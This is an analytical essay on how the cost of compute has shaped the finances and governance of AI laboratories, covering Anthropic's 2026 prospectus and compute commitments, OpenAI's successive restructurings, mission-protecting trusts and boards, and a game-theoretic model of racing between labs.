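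In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $33.2 billion, and all its compute, including compute for research, cost $18.8 billion. A nonprofit can sell services too, as many hospitals do, so a laboratory with that much revenue might not need shareholders to cover its current costs. But Anthropic first had to train models good enough to sell. In 2024, it had less than $400 million in revenue and lost $2.98 billion on operations, and investors covered most of that loss. Premise 5 therefore applies most clearly to the years before a laboratory has much to sell.

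### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. News reports took very different totals from it for the company's compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing in future years. The totals differ mostly because some include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or planned purchases with no fixed price.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
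| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases agreed by the end of June 2026, without equipment leases |
| $417 billion | Firm contracts since late 2025 to rent chips and servers |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's chips from 2028 to 2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the prospectus, including one that Anthropic can cancel and the estimate for Google's chips |
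| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the November update, running to 2045, without the estimate for Google's chips |
| $900.9 billion | The same total in a later version of the prospectus |

The figures of $542 billion to $567 billion come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on the last day of 2025, which cannot be right because Anthropic's minimum purchases were only about $55 billion then and it signed many of the contracts in 2026. Tom's Hardware added up the individual deals and got about $800 billion. The largest deals are Broadcom's leases at $161.2 billion, SpaceXAI's contract at up to $120.5 billion, Google's at $114.5 billion or more and Amazon's at $110 billion or more.

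The $900.9 billion total is the best figure for what Anthropic has agreed to pay, but it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of planned purchases whose amounts are not fixed. With those included, the full sum could pass $1 trillion. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Tom's Hardware calculated a similar $103 billion a year from five of the contracts.

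Earlier in 2026, OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing through 2030 to about $750 billion. This is similar to the total of Anthropic's contracts, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI's figure is a projection.

### Ordering capacity before the revenue exists

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much revenue it will have when the capacity arrives. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that revenue can drop quickly because customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of the infrastructure bill is fixed. If growth is slower than expected, the company could run short of cash and default on its financing.

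Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. After another 15 months, it would be almost seven times as large if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but three times as large if growth slowed to 25%. If growth did slow to 25%, a company that had ordered capacity for the faster rate would have more than twice as much as its revenue could support.

Underestimating demand is also expensive, and it led Anthropic to spend $5 billion on short-term compute in one quarter. The company's revenue per dollar of compute rose partly because it had bought its capacity for early 2026 before demand surged, so revenue grew without a matching rise in cost. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

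Anthropic can cancel one large contract, with SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027. That contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, more than a third of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates. Without it, the estimate falls to about $66 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, so it could take the chips back while Anthropic still needs them.

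### Suppliers who are also investors and customers

In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could therefore report growing sales partly because it had helped finance the buyer. Similarly, Broadcom's loans to Anthropic of up to $42 billion could pay for about a third of one five-year lease of computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, and Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. If Broadcom's sales rise, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the demand would exist without its loans.

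Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they might put their own products first when computing is scarce. Some of its other revenue is also doubtful evidence of lasting demand. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that were distilling Claude.

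Supplier money is too small to cover most of the orders, though. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and can lend it $15 billion more, against orders of at least $110 billion. Google has invested about $23 billion and can lend about $20 billion more, against orders of about $121 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all of this money on computing from these two suppliers, it would have to find about two-thirds of the cost elsewhere.

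The greater danger is that one disappointment would hit the same companies several times. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and suppliers lose promised revenue. Broadcom would then be exposed as Anthropic's shareholder, lender, guarantor and supplier. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that guarantees like Broadcom's may protect a single lender while concentrating risk in the financial system.

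### Why Anthropic raised more than it had spent

Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised from investors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by mid-2026 and still had $131 billion of it. The difference of about $10 billion is close to its operating losses from 2024 to mid-2026, which totaled $11.7 billion, including some non-cash costs. It had only $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, so most of the money arrived in the next six months, as its business approached a profit.

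Anthropic wanted so much more because of its commitments. About $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company had $132 billion at that point, and the share sale raised that to about $250 billion before fees. This is enough to cover that year's commitments more than three times over, without any revenue.

Whether Anthropic's $250 billion in cash covers the payments due by the end of 2030 depends on its revenue. Suppose revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Adjusted operating profit that quarter, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin. Adding the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute gives about $12.4 billion a quarter for computing, or roughly $210 billion by the end of 2030. With its cash, the company would have about $460 billion to meet the roughly $450 billion due by then. This rough calculation ignores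 tax and interest, and it leaves almost nothing for payments after 2030 or for new contracts. But it suggests that Anthropic needs more capital chiefly to grow, as long as it can keep its current revenue.

Anthropic must spend heavily to keep its revenue. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers can also switch to cheaper open-weight models, and the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to data from the research firm Morningstar. If Anthropic stopped training new models to save money, it could lose the income that pays for its contracts.

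OpenAI spent 2.6 times its revenue in 2025, so the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 has to cover its monthly losses as well as future costs.

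## How has the need for capital shaped AI organisations?

In the United States a charity can accept gifts, borrow, sell services and make a profit, but it has no owners, cannot sell shares and may not pay its profit out to anyone. A laboratory that wants money from investors who expect a share of its future profits therefore needs a company in its structure. Its founders must then decide how much investors can earn, who appoints the directors and what those directors must do when profit and mission conflict. OpenAI has changed these terms several times since 2019, each time giving the cost of compute as a reason.

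### OpenAI's capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which the board of the original nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit that OpenAI agreed with each of them in advance, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds, as it made progress.

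TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who puts in $10 million and can keep up to $1 billion. The payout at which the cap takes effect depends on how much of the company the $10 million buys. If it buys 1%, and ignoring later share issues, a total payout of $50 billion would give the investor $500 million, which is below the cap. A payout of $300 billion would make the 1% worth $3 billion, of which the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. The company would therefore have to pay out more than $100 billion before this investor's cap gave the nonprofit anything. With a cap of 10 times the investment, which TechCrunch thought might have been enough, the threshold would be $10 billion.

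Compute was the main reason for the change, and staffing was another. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping staff, who would get something like shares in a start-up. Sutskever wrote on Reddit the same day that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without massively increasing its investment in compute.

Investors had little power over OpenAI, which could put all its cash back into research and never pay them anything. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including whether to pay investors. OpenAI also wrote that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if OpenAI's investors got nothing, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety.

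### Microsoft's billion dollars

Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times the total cash donations OpenAI had received. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two agreed to develop supercomputers together. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. Building a product was the obvious way to cover the cost, it said, but would have changed its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

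Microsoft paid for a licence to the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, but not to AGI itself, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a critique by a former OpenAI employee and three legal advocates.

The deal kept OpenAI out of the product business for only about a year. In March 2019 it wrote that it was working only on new technology, and that it hoped to figure out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. OpenAI later explained that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. The need for capital had changed what the staff worked on, even though the formal safeguards, the nonprofit board's full control and the caps, were still in place.

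### When the board used its control

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was reinstated within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

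People disagree about how much money motivated the OpenAI employees who revolted over Sam Altman's dismissal. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene at the company, and attributed the revolt to employees' financial stakes. OpenAI replied that nothing supported this and that staff were backing leaders who had given years to the mission. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not on safety concerns.

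The way OpenAI had raised money made its staff's threat to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal more credible. Microsoft already ran the computers that OpenAI's researchers used, so it could plausibly offer them the same work. The employees also held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* noted. A laboratory's need for capital can therefore limit what its board can do in practice, even when the board has full legal control.

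### OpenAI's move to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It argued that rivals' spending showed how much the mission would now cost, and that investors providing this much capital "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the shares and use the money from them for health care, education and science. In May 2025 OpenAI said it would remove the caps on returns.

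OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) has the fullest defence of the change. OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because it could not offer them a familiar kind of share. Those who did join had made their money conditional on a change of structure in the near future. OpenAI gave no names or sums, and it was defending a plan it wanted to carry out, so outsiders cannot tell how much money the old structure cost it. The investors' condition is better evidence, because it means they had asked for the change in writing.

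The letter's evidence on compute is weaker. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Even the 3.4-month doubling time gives only a 130-fold increase over two years. The rest of the increase came from GPT-1 being a small model for its time. OpenAI also wrote that developing GPT-3 cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run cost about $2 million, and OpenAI has reported raising roughly $1.2 billion in total up to 2020, including donations. OpenAI did need far more capital by 2025, but it could have shown this without these figures.

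The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had a say because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

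### What the attorneys general required

Both offices agreed not to object as long as OpenAI kept certain commitments. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company must have the same mission as the Foundation. When its directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's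 board, including Kolter.

The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI contains more on supervision. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a plan at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the special shares that carry the right to appoint directors.

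Not For Private Gain describes the safety veto as the biggest improvement on the December 2024 plan, but considers the new structure worse than that of 2019. The old company had to put the mission first in every decision, while the new one has to do so only on safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying, the directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The Foundation has also lost its special right to govern AGI.

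Shareholders also gained some power over the directors. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation votes its 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares must be in favour. New share sales make removal easier by diluting the Foundation's stake. If the Foundation bought nothing in the March 2026 round, its stake fell to about 22%, and a removal would need 86% of the other shares. Its right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

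It is harder to tell whether the Foundation got a fair price for giving up the profits above the caps. Press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's stake at about 2%. Suppose all the caps took effect once the company had paid out a total of X. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get 2% of the first X and all of the rest. Under the new terms, it gets 26% of all payouts. The old terms would therefore pay it more if total payouts exceeded about 1.3 times X.

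OpenAI has not published its caps, so nobody outside the company can calculate X, which grew whenever OpenAI took money from new capped investors. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would improve the new terms, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when its safety committee might need to be cautious.

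### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. They formed a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns and no charity controlling it. Its stated mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Shareholders can sue a conventional company's board for putting a mission ahead of their profits. Becoming a public benefit corporation protects the board from such suits, and companies have to do little in return, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. In Delaware, a public benefit corporation has to report to its shareholders on its mission only every other year, and it can keep the reports private.

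Anthropic's founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explains the arrangement and reports the founders' view that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This view applies the premise about staying at the frontier to safety, and it gave the founders a reason to accept investors from the start.

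The trust holds a special class of share that lets it choose some of Anthropic's directors. At first it chose one of five, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Raising money could therefore strengthen the trust as a safeguard.

A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, which gave investors a safeguard. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed to this rule. A Harvard Law School paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter praised it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried thinks the trustees will avoid going too far if investors can remove them.

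He and Reiter compare such trustees to the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In 2021 that board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever overrode the board and gave the distributor permanent rights. The board's decision cost investors a great deal and led to the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman.

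Under the arrangement in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the trust now chooses four of seven directors. Founder LLC holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four founders can decide a general shareholder vote. By Financial Express's figures, the founders also own about 3.2% of the ordinary shares each, or roughly 22% together.

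The process for removing the trust has changed too. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that removal now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders. Investors could no longer remove the trust against the founders' wishes, so the check that Fried relied on now belongs mainly to the founders. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model for more tests. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way, and expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay and the trust to take over afterwards.

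The trust has no direct power over releases. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It has to act through the directors it appoints. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger power on paper, though most of the people who appointed it also sit on the company's board.

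### Joining a rich parent

A laboratory can get capital without outside investors if it belongs to a company that earns enough elsewhere. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2018 Karpathy told Musk that Google's parent would hardly notice DeepMind's costs. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking Google for a more independent legal status, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement to grant it. Investors in such a laboratory own shares in its parent, which also appoints its management. The parent also decides how much to protect the laboratory's mission, and it has little reason to agree to much protection when it is paying for the chips.

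Musk, whose proposal to fund OpenAI through Tesla had failed, started xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it later dropped that status. It had raised more than $12 billion from investors by May 2025, and it became part of SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX's stock market listing that year concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. No one appointed to protect a mission can overrule him at SpaceX, whereas OpenAI's Foundation can overrule Altman.

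A rich parent company can also decide that its chips are worth more to another company than to its own AI laboratory. SpaceXAI rents the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor, for billions of dollars a year. Instead of persuading investors to fund its next model, a laboratory inside a parent company has to persuade the parent that the model is the best use of the chips.

### Staying small

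OpenAI's first years are the best-documented example of a frontier laboratory funded by gifts. Besides $137 million in cash, it received computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google and $1.8 million from Amazon, for a total of about $240 million. A laboratory funded by gifts on this scale can do a great deal of research below the frontier, and it has no investors who could ask it to change its structure.

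A charity still depends on its funders. Musk withheld donations to OpenAI as a bargaining tool in 2017, and Microsoft at first wanted publicity in return for its discount on computing. A charity with many donors is less vulnerable to such pressure than one that depends on a single rich person, but fewer people can pay its compute bill as it grows. Laboratories that use public computers depend on the committees that allocate time on them.

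Some small laboratories have chosen to be ordinary companies. Fried and Reiter note that Sutskever and Mira Murati, another former OpenAI leader, each founded a company after leaving, and that both companies were set up without a body that could overrule investors to protect a mission. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion on those terms without a product. Anthropic raised far more with a trust meant to protect its mission, so the choice is about control rather than money.

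### Did each need for money loosen a safeguard?

| Design | What investors get | Who chooses the directors | What protects the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | A return up to a cap | The nonprofit's board | A duty to put the mission first in every decision |
| OpenAI's plan of December 2024 (dropped) | Ordinary shares | Shareholders | A duty to balance mission and profit |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | Ordinary shares | The Foundation | Mission first on safety and security, and a veto on releases |
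| Anthropic since its listing | Ordinary shares with 49.9% of general votes | The trust (four of seven) and the founders (three) | A duty to balance mission and profit, and the trust's majority on the board |
| A laboratory inside a parent | Shares in the parent | The parent | What the parent agrees to |
| A nonprofit laboratory | No return | Its own board | Charity law |

OpenAI's history mostly fits the suspicion. It took on investors in 2019, launched a commercial product in 2020, and in 2025 ended the caps on investors' returns and accepted a narrower duty to its mission. It made each change when it wanted more money than its existing structure had brought in. In 2025, however, the attorneys general pushed the other way, and the Foundation ended up with more control and a larger stake than OpenAI had first proposed. The proposed stake reported in January 2025 was worth about $30 billion,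 less than a quarter of what the Foundation received.

At Anthropic, the trust's share of the board grew while the company raised money, and investors lost influence when it listed. Anthropic may have had better terms than OpenAI because it was in a stronger position. In 2024 OpenAI was losing money and depended on a few large backers, whereas Anthropic went public with fast-growing revenue and more than $130 billion in cash. At the listing, its chief executive, Amodei, promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure, but the rules that bind him are less firm than that promise. How the company acts when keeping the promise first costs shareholders a lot of money will be better evidence of its commitment than anything in the prospectus.

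### Is the control real?

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The closest counterexample is the board's dismissal of Altman, but it supports Weissman's view more than it refutes it, since the board could not make the dismissal last.

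Not For Private Gain objects more specifically to the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. In October 2025 every Foundation director except Kolter sat on both. These directors have to put the mission first in their Foundation role but weigh it against profit in their company role. If they come to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's board is no check on the company. Fried thinks the current directors, whom Altman selected, are unlikely to do anything drastic. But he judges the structure by what less friendly successors could do in later decades, and thinks they would be no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were.

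In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed one director from outside this circle, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though he only observes the company's board. The safety committee's veto is also now part of agreements with two attorneys general, which OpenAI cannot quietly rewrite. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that this is stronger than the earlier proposals. She also warned that companies have to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well they govern themselves. Outsiders might be unable to tell whether a safety committee had quietly delayed a dangerous model or had never objected to anything.

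At Anthropic the doubts are about the founders. Frazier called the choice of trustees a gamble on their character, and the founders helped pick the initial trustees. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, complained that giving seven founders full power leaves shareholders no way to hold the company to account. Weissman, by contrast, fears that investors will get their way.

### Needing capital and needing to be for-profit

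OpenAI's leaders have defended every change by arguing that no other structure could have raised the money, as Altman told the court in 2026. The history supports part of that argument, since donors never offered billions and investors did as soon as OpenAI could offer them a return. Fried dislikes the result but accepts that it was perhaps the best OpenAI could do. He thinks nobody would have designed such an arrangement, but because the founders had started with a charity, each need for funds left them few options.

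However, OpenAI uses the argument to justify more than it supports. A laboratory's need for billions shows that investors have to get a return, but not that the return has to be unlimited, that the company has to weigh profit against its mission, or that investors have to elect the directors. Investors accepted a cap from 2019 until the 2024 round, by which time they had valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November 2026 from investors who knew that a trust and seven founders would outvote them. Investors have insisted much harder on a full share of the profits than on control. Compute costs therefore explain the end of the caps fairly well, but they are a poor explanation for OpenAI's first plan to end the nonprofit's control as well.

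Hiring is another reason for an AI organisation to be a company. Even if donors had paid for every chip, OpenAI would have had to compete for researchers with companies that could give them shares. Its 2025 letter lists the need to pay engineers competitively alongside the need for compute.

Altman said in September 2026 that going public during a big change in what models can do might push OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. They can apply pressure too, as the conditions on its 2024 funding showed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also expected some investors to discount Anthropic's shares because of its legal duty to balance their interests against humanity's.

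If shares in a future OpenAI listing sell badly because of the Foundation's powers, Fried would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general and ask them to change the 2025 agreement. California's agreement can end only with both parties' written consent.

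## Is compute growth a reason to spend or a result of spending?

OpenAI and Anthropic raised money to keep up with a growth rate that they were helping to set. In the 2018 analysis that measured this rate, OpenAI wrote that better chips had played a part, but that the growth was "primarily propelled by researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel" and by their willingness to pay for it. It thought the trend could last several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists".

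Current figures suggest that cheaper chips account for roughly a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth in compute for the largest language-model training runs, measured in doublings, and bigger budgets account for the rest. If every laboratory froze its budget, compute for the largest runs would double about every 21 months, as training compute did before 2010. So most of the growth that a laboratory cites as a reason to spend comes from laboratories, including that one, spending more.

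The argument can still be right for any one laboratory. When Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs in 2017, he thought Google's AI team had around 100,000, and Google would not have bought fewer if OpenAI had held back. The argument is weaker for a laboratory near the front, because its own training runs helped set the trend it has to match. Some of the growth since 2020 came from others catching up with OpenAI's GPT-3.

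A leading lab's budget also depends on much more than the size of its largest training runs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, according to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"). At the rental prices used earlier for Grok 4, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $125 million to $250 million. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, mostly on other things.

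### Two laboratories and one choice

Suppose that two laboratories, A and B, each choose between holding and racing. A laboratory that holds lets its compute grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, and one that races raises its budget to grow faster. Four quantities determine what they should do:

- a is the gain from pulling ahead of the other laboratory.
- b is the loss from falling behind it.
- k is the cost of racing, minus the new business that better models bring in.
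- h is the harm that each racing laboratory does to both of them, for example through an accident that turns the public against AI.

If both hold, each gets zero. If both race, neither pulls ahead, and each gets −k − 2h. If only A races, A gets a − k − h and B gets −b − h. With a and b at 5, k at 2 and h at 1, each gets −4 if both race, while A gets 2 and B gets −6 if only A races.

| | B holds | B races |
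|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| A races | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B holds, and −4 instead of −6 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get −4 each, although each would do better if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether racing is the better choice depends on the values. It is better against a rival that holds if a is greater than k + h, and against a rival that races if b is greater than k + h.

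| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| a and b both above k + h, and k + 2h above zero | Prisoner's dilemma: both race and both regret it |
| Only b above k + h, and k + 2h above zero | Each holds if it trusts the other to hold, and races otherwise |
| Only a above k + h | One leads and the other prefers to follow |
| Neither above k + h | Both hold without any agreement |
| k + 2h below zero | Both race and both are better off for it |

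Judging by its accounts, Anthropic seems to belong in the last row if the harm it suffers is small. Its customers already pay it more than it spends on compute, so racing may earn it more than it costs. OpenAI, which still loses money, seems closer to the first row. Falling behind is expensive for both companies, because customers move quickly to newer models.

The payoffs also cover only the two laboratories. A race could suit both of them and still be bad for the public, who would bear most of the harm from a serious accident. The laboratories would then have no reason to agree on a slower pace, and only a government could impose one.

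Statements by the companies' leaders do not settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow down, while the industry kept investing heavily in more capable systems. Leaders in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would leaders who wanted credit for caution without slowing down.

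Actual delays are better evidence. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about a fifth in six weeks. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither company would have delayed at all.

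But the laboratories choose again every few months, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each holds for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other races. With the payoffs above, a laboratory that races first gains 2 in that round and then loses 4 in every later one. Racing first leaves it worse off overall if it values each round at more than a third as much as the one before.

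This works only if each laboratory can see what the others are doing, and if those that fall behind can still catch up. The second condition may not hold for long. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors, and the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If the first laboratory to achieve it could never be caught, the others would have no later chance to punish it.

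### The safety case for frontier spending

Anthropic has a reason to race that does not depend on profit. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some safety research needs the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some methods, such as debate, work only on large models. In debate, models argue so that a person can judge their claims. Researchers also have to learn how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can show it convincingly. A safety-minded organisation therefore has to work with frontier models, and building them takes large amounts of capital.

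Anthropic's argument is also circular. It expected powerful AI soon because compute was growing exponentially, and it saw plenty of room for more growth because training still cost far less than the Hubble telescope. So the danger it used to justify its spending came largely from other laboratories' spending. That can still be a good reason to spend if the others would have gone ahead anyway. Anthropic also acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since research meant to make AI safer could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

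The weakest step in the argument is from needing frontier models to needing to own them. Outside researchers can study a leading model if its developer gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the access has so far fallen short of that, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Outside researchers also cannot decide how the developer trains its next model.

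Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another reason to doubt that safety research needs ever-larger models. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and would like an extra year or two to study them. If he is right, researchers with access to current models can do a great deal of useful work before anyone builds the next one.

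### Does a careful competitor speed up the race?

Critics say that another well-funded laboratory makes everyone go faster. Anthropic was cautious about this at first. It trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released it when the gap to the best public models had narrowed. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", but adds that this was never a hard public commitment. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race.

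It is hard to tell how much Anthropic sped up its rivals. In December 2024 OpenAI cited rivals' spending to justify its need for capital, as the critics would expect. But Google was spending far more than Anthropic at the time, and OpenAI had taken its first $1 billion from Microsoft two years before Anthropic existed.

Critics also expect revenue to change what a safety-minded laboratory is willing to do, and the evidence for this is clearer. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, implied that it would pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, traces how the policy loosened as the company's valuation rose, and notes that the original policy already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

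Anthropic attributed the change to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company kept all its existing protections and added regular risk reports. It also promised to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. In terms of the game, Anthropic moved from promising to hold whatever others did to promising to hold if others do. Growing investment and competition would both have encouraged this change, so the timing alone does not show which mattered more.

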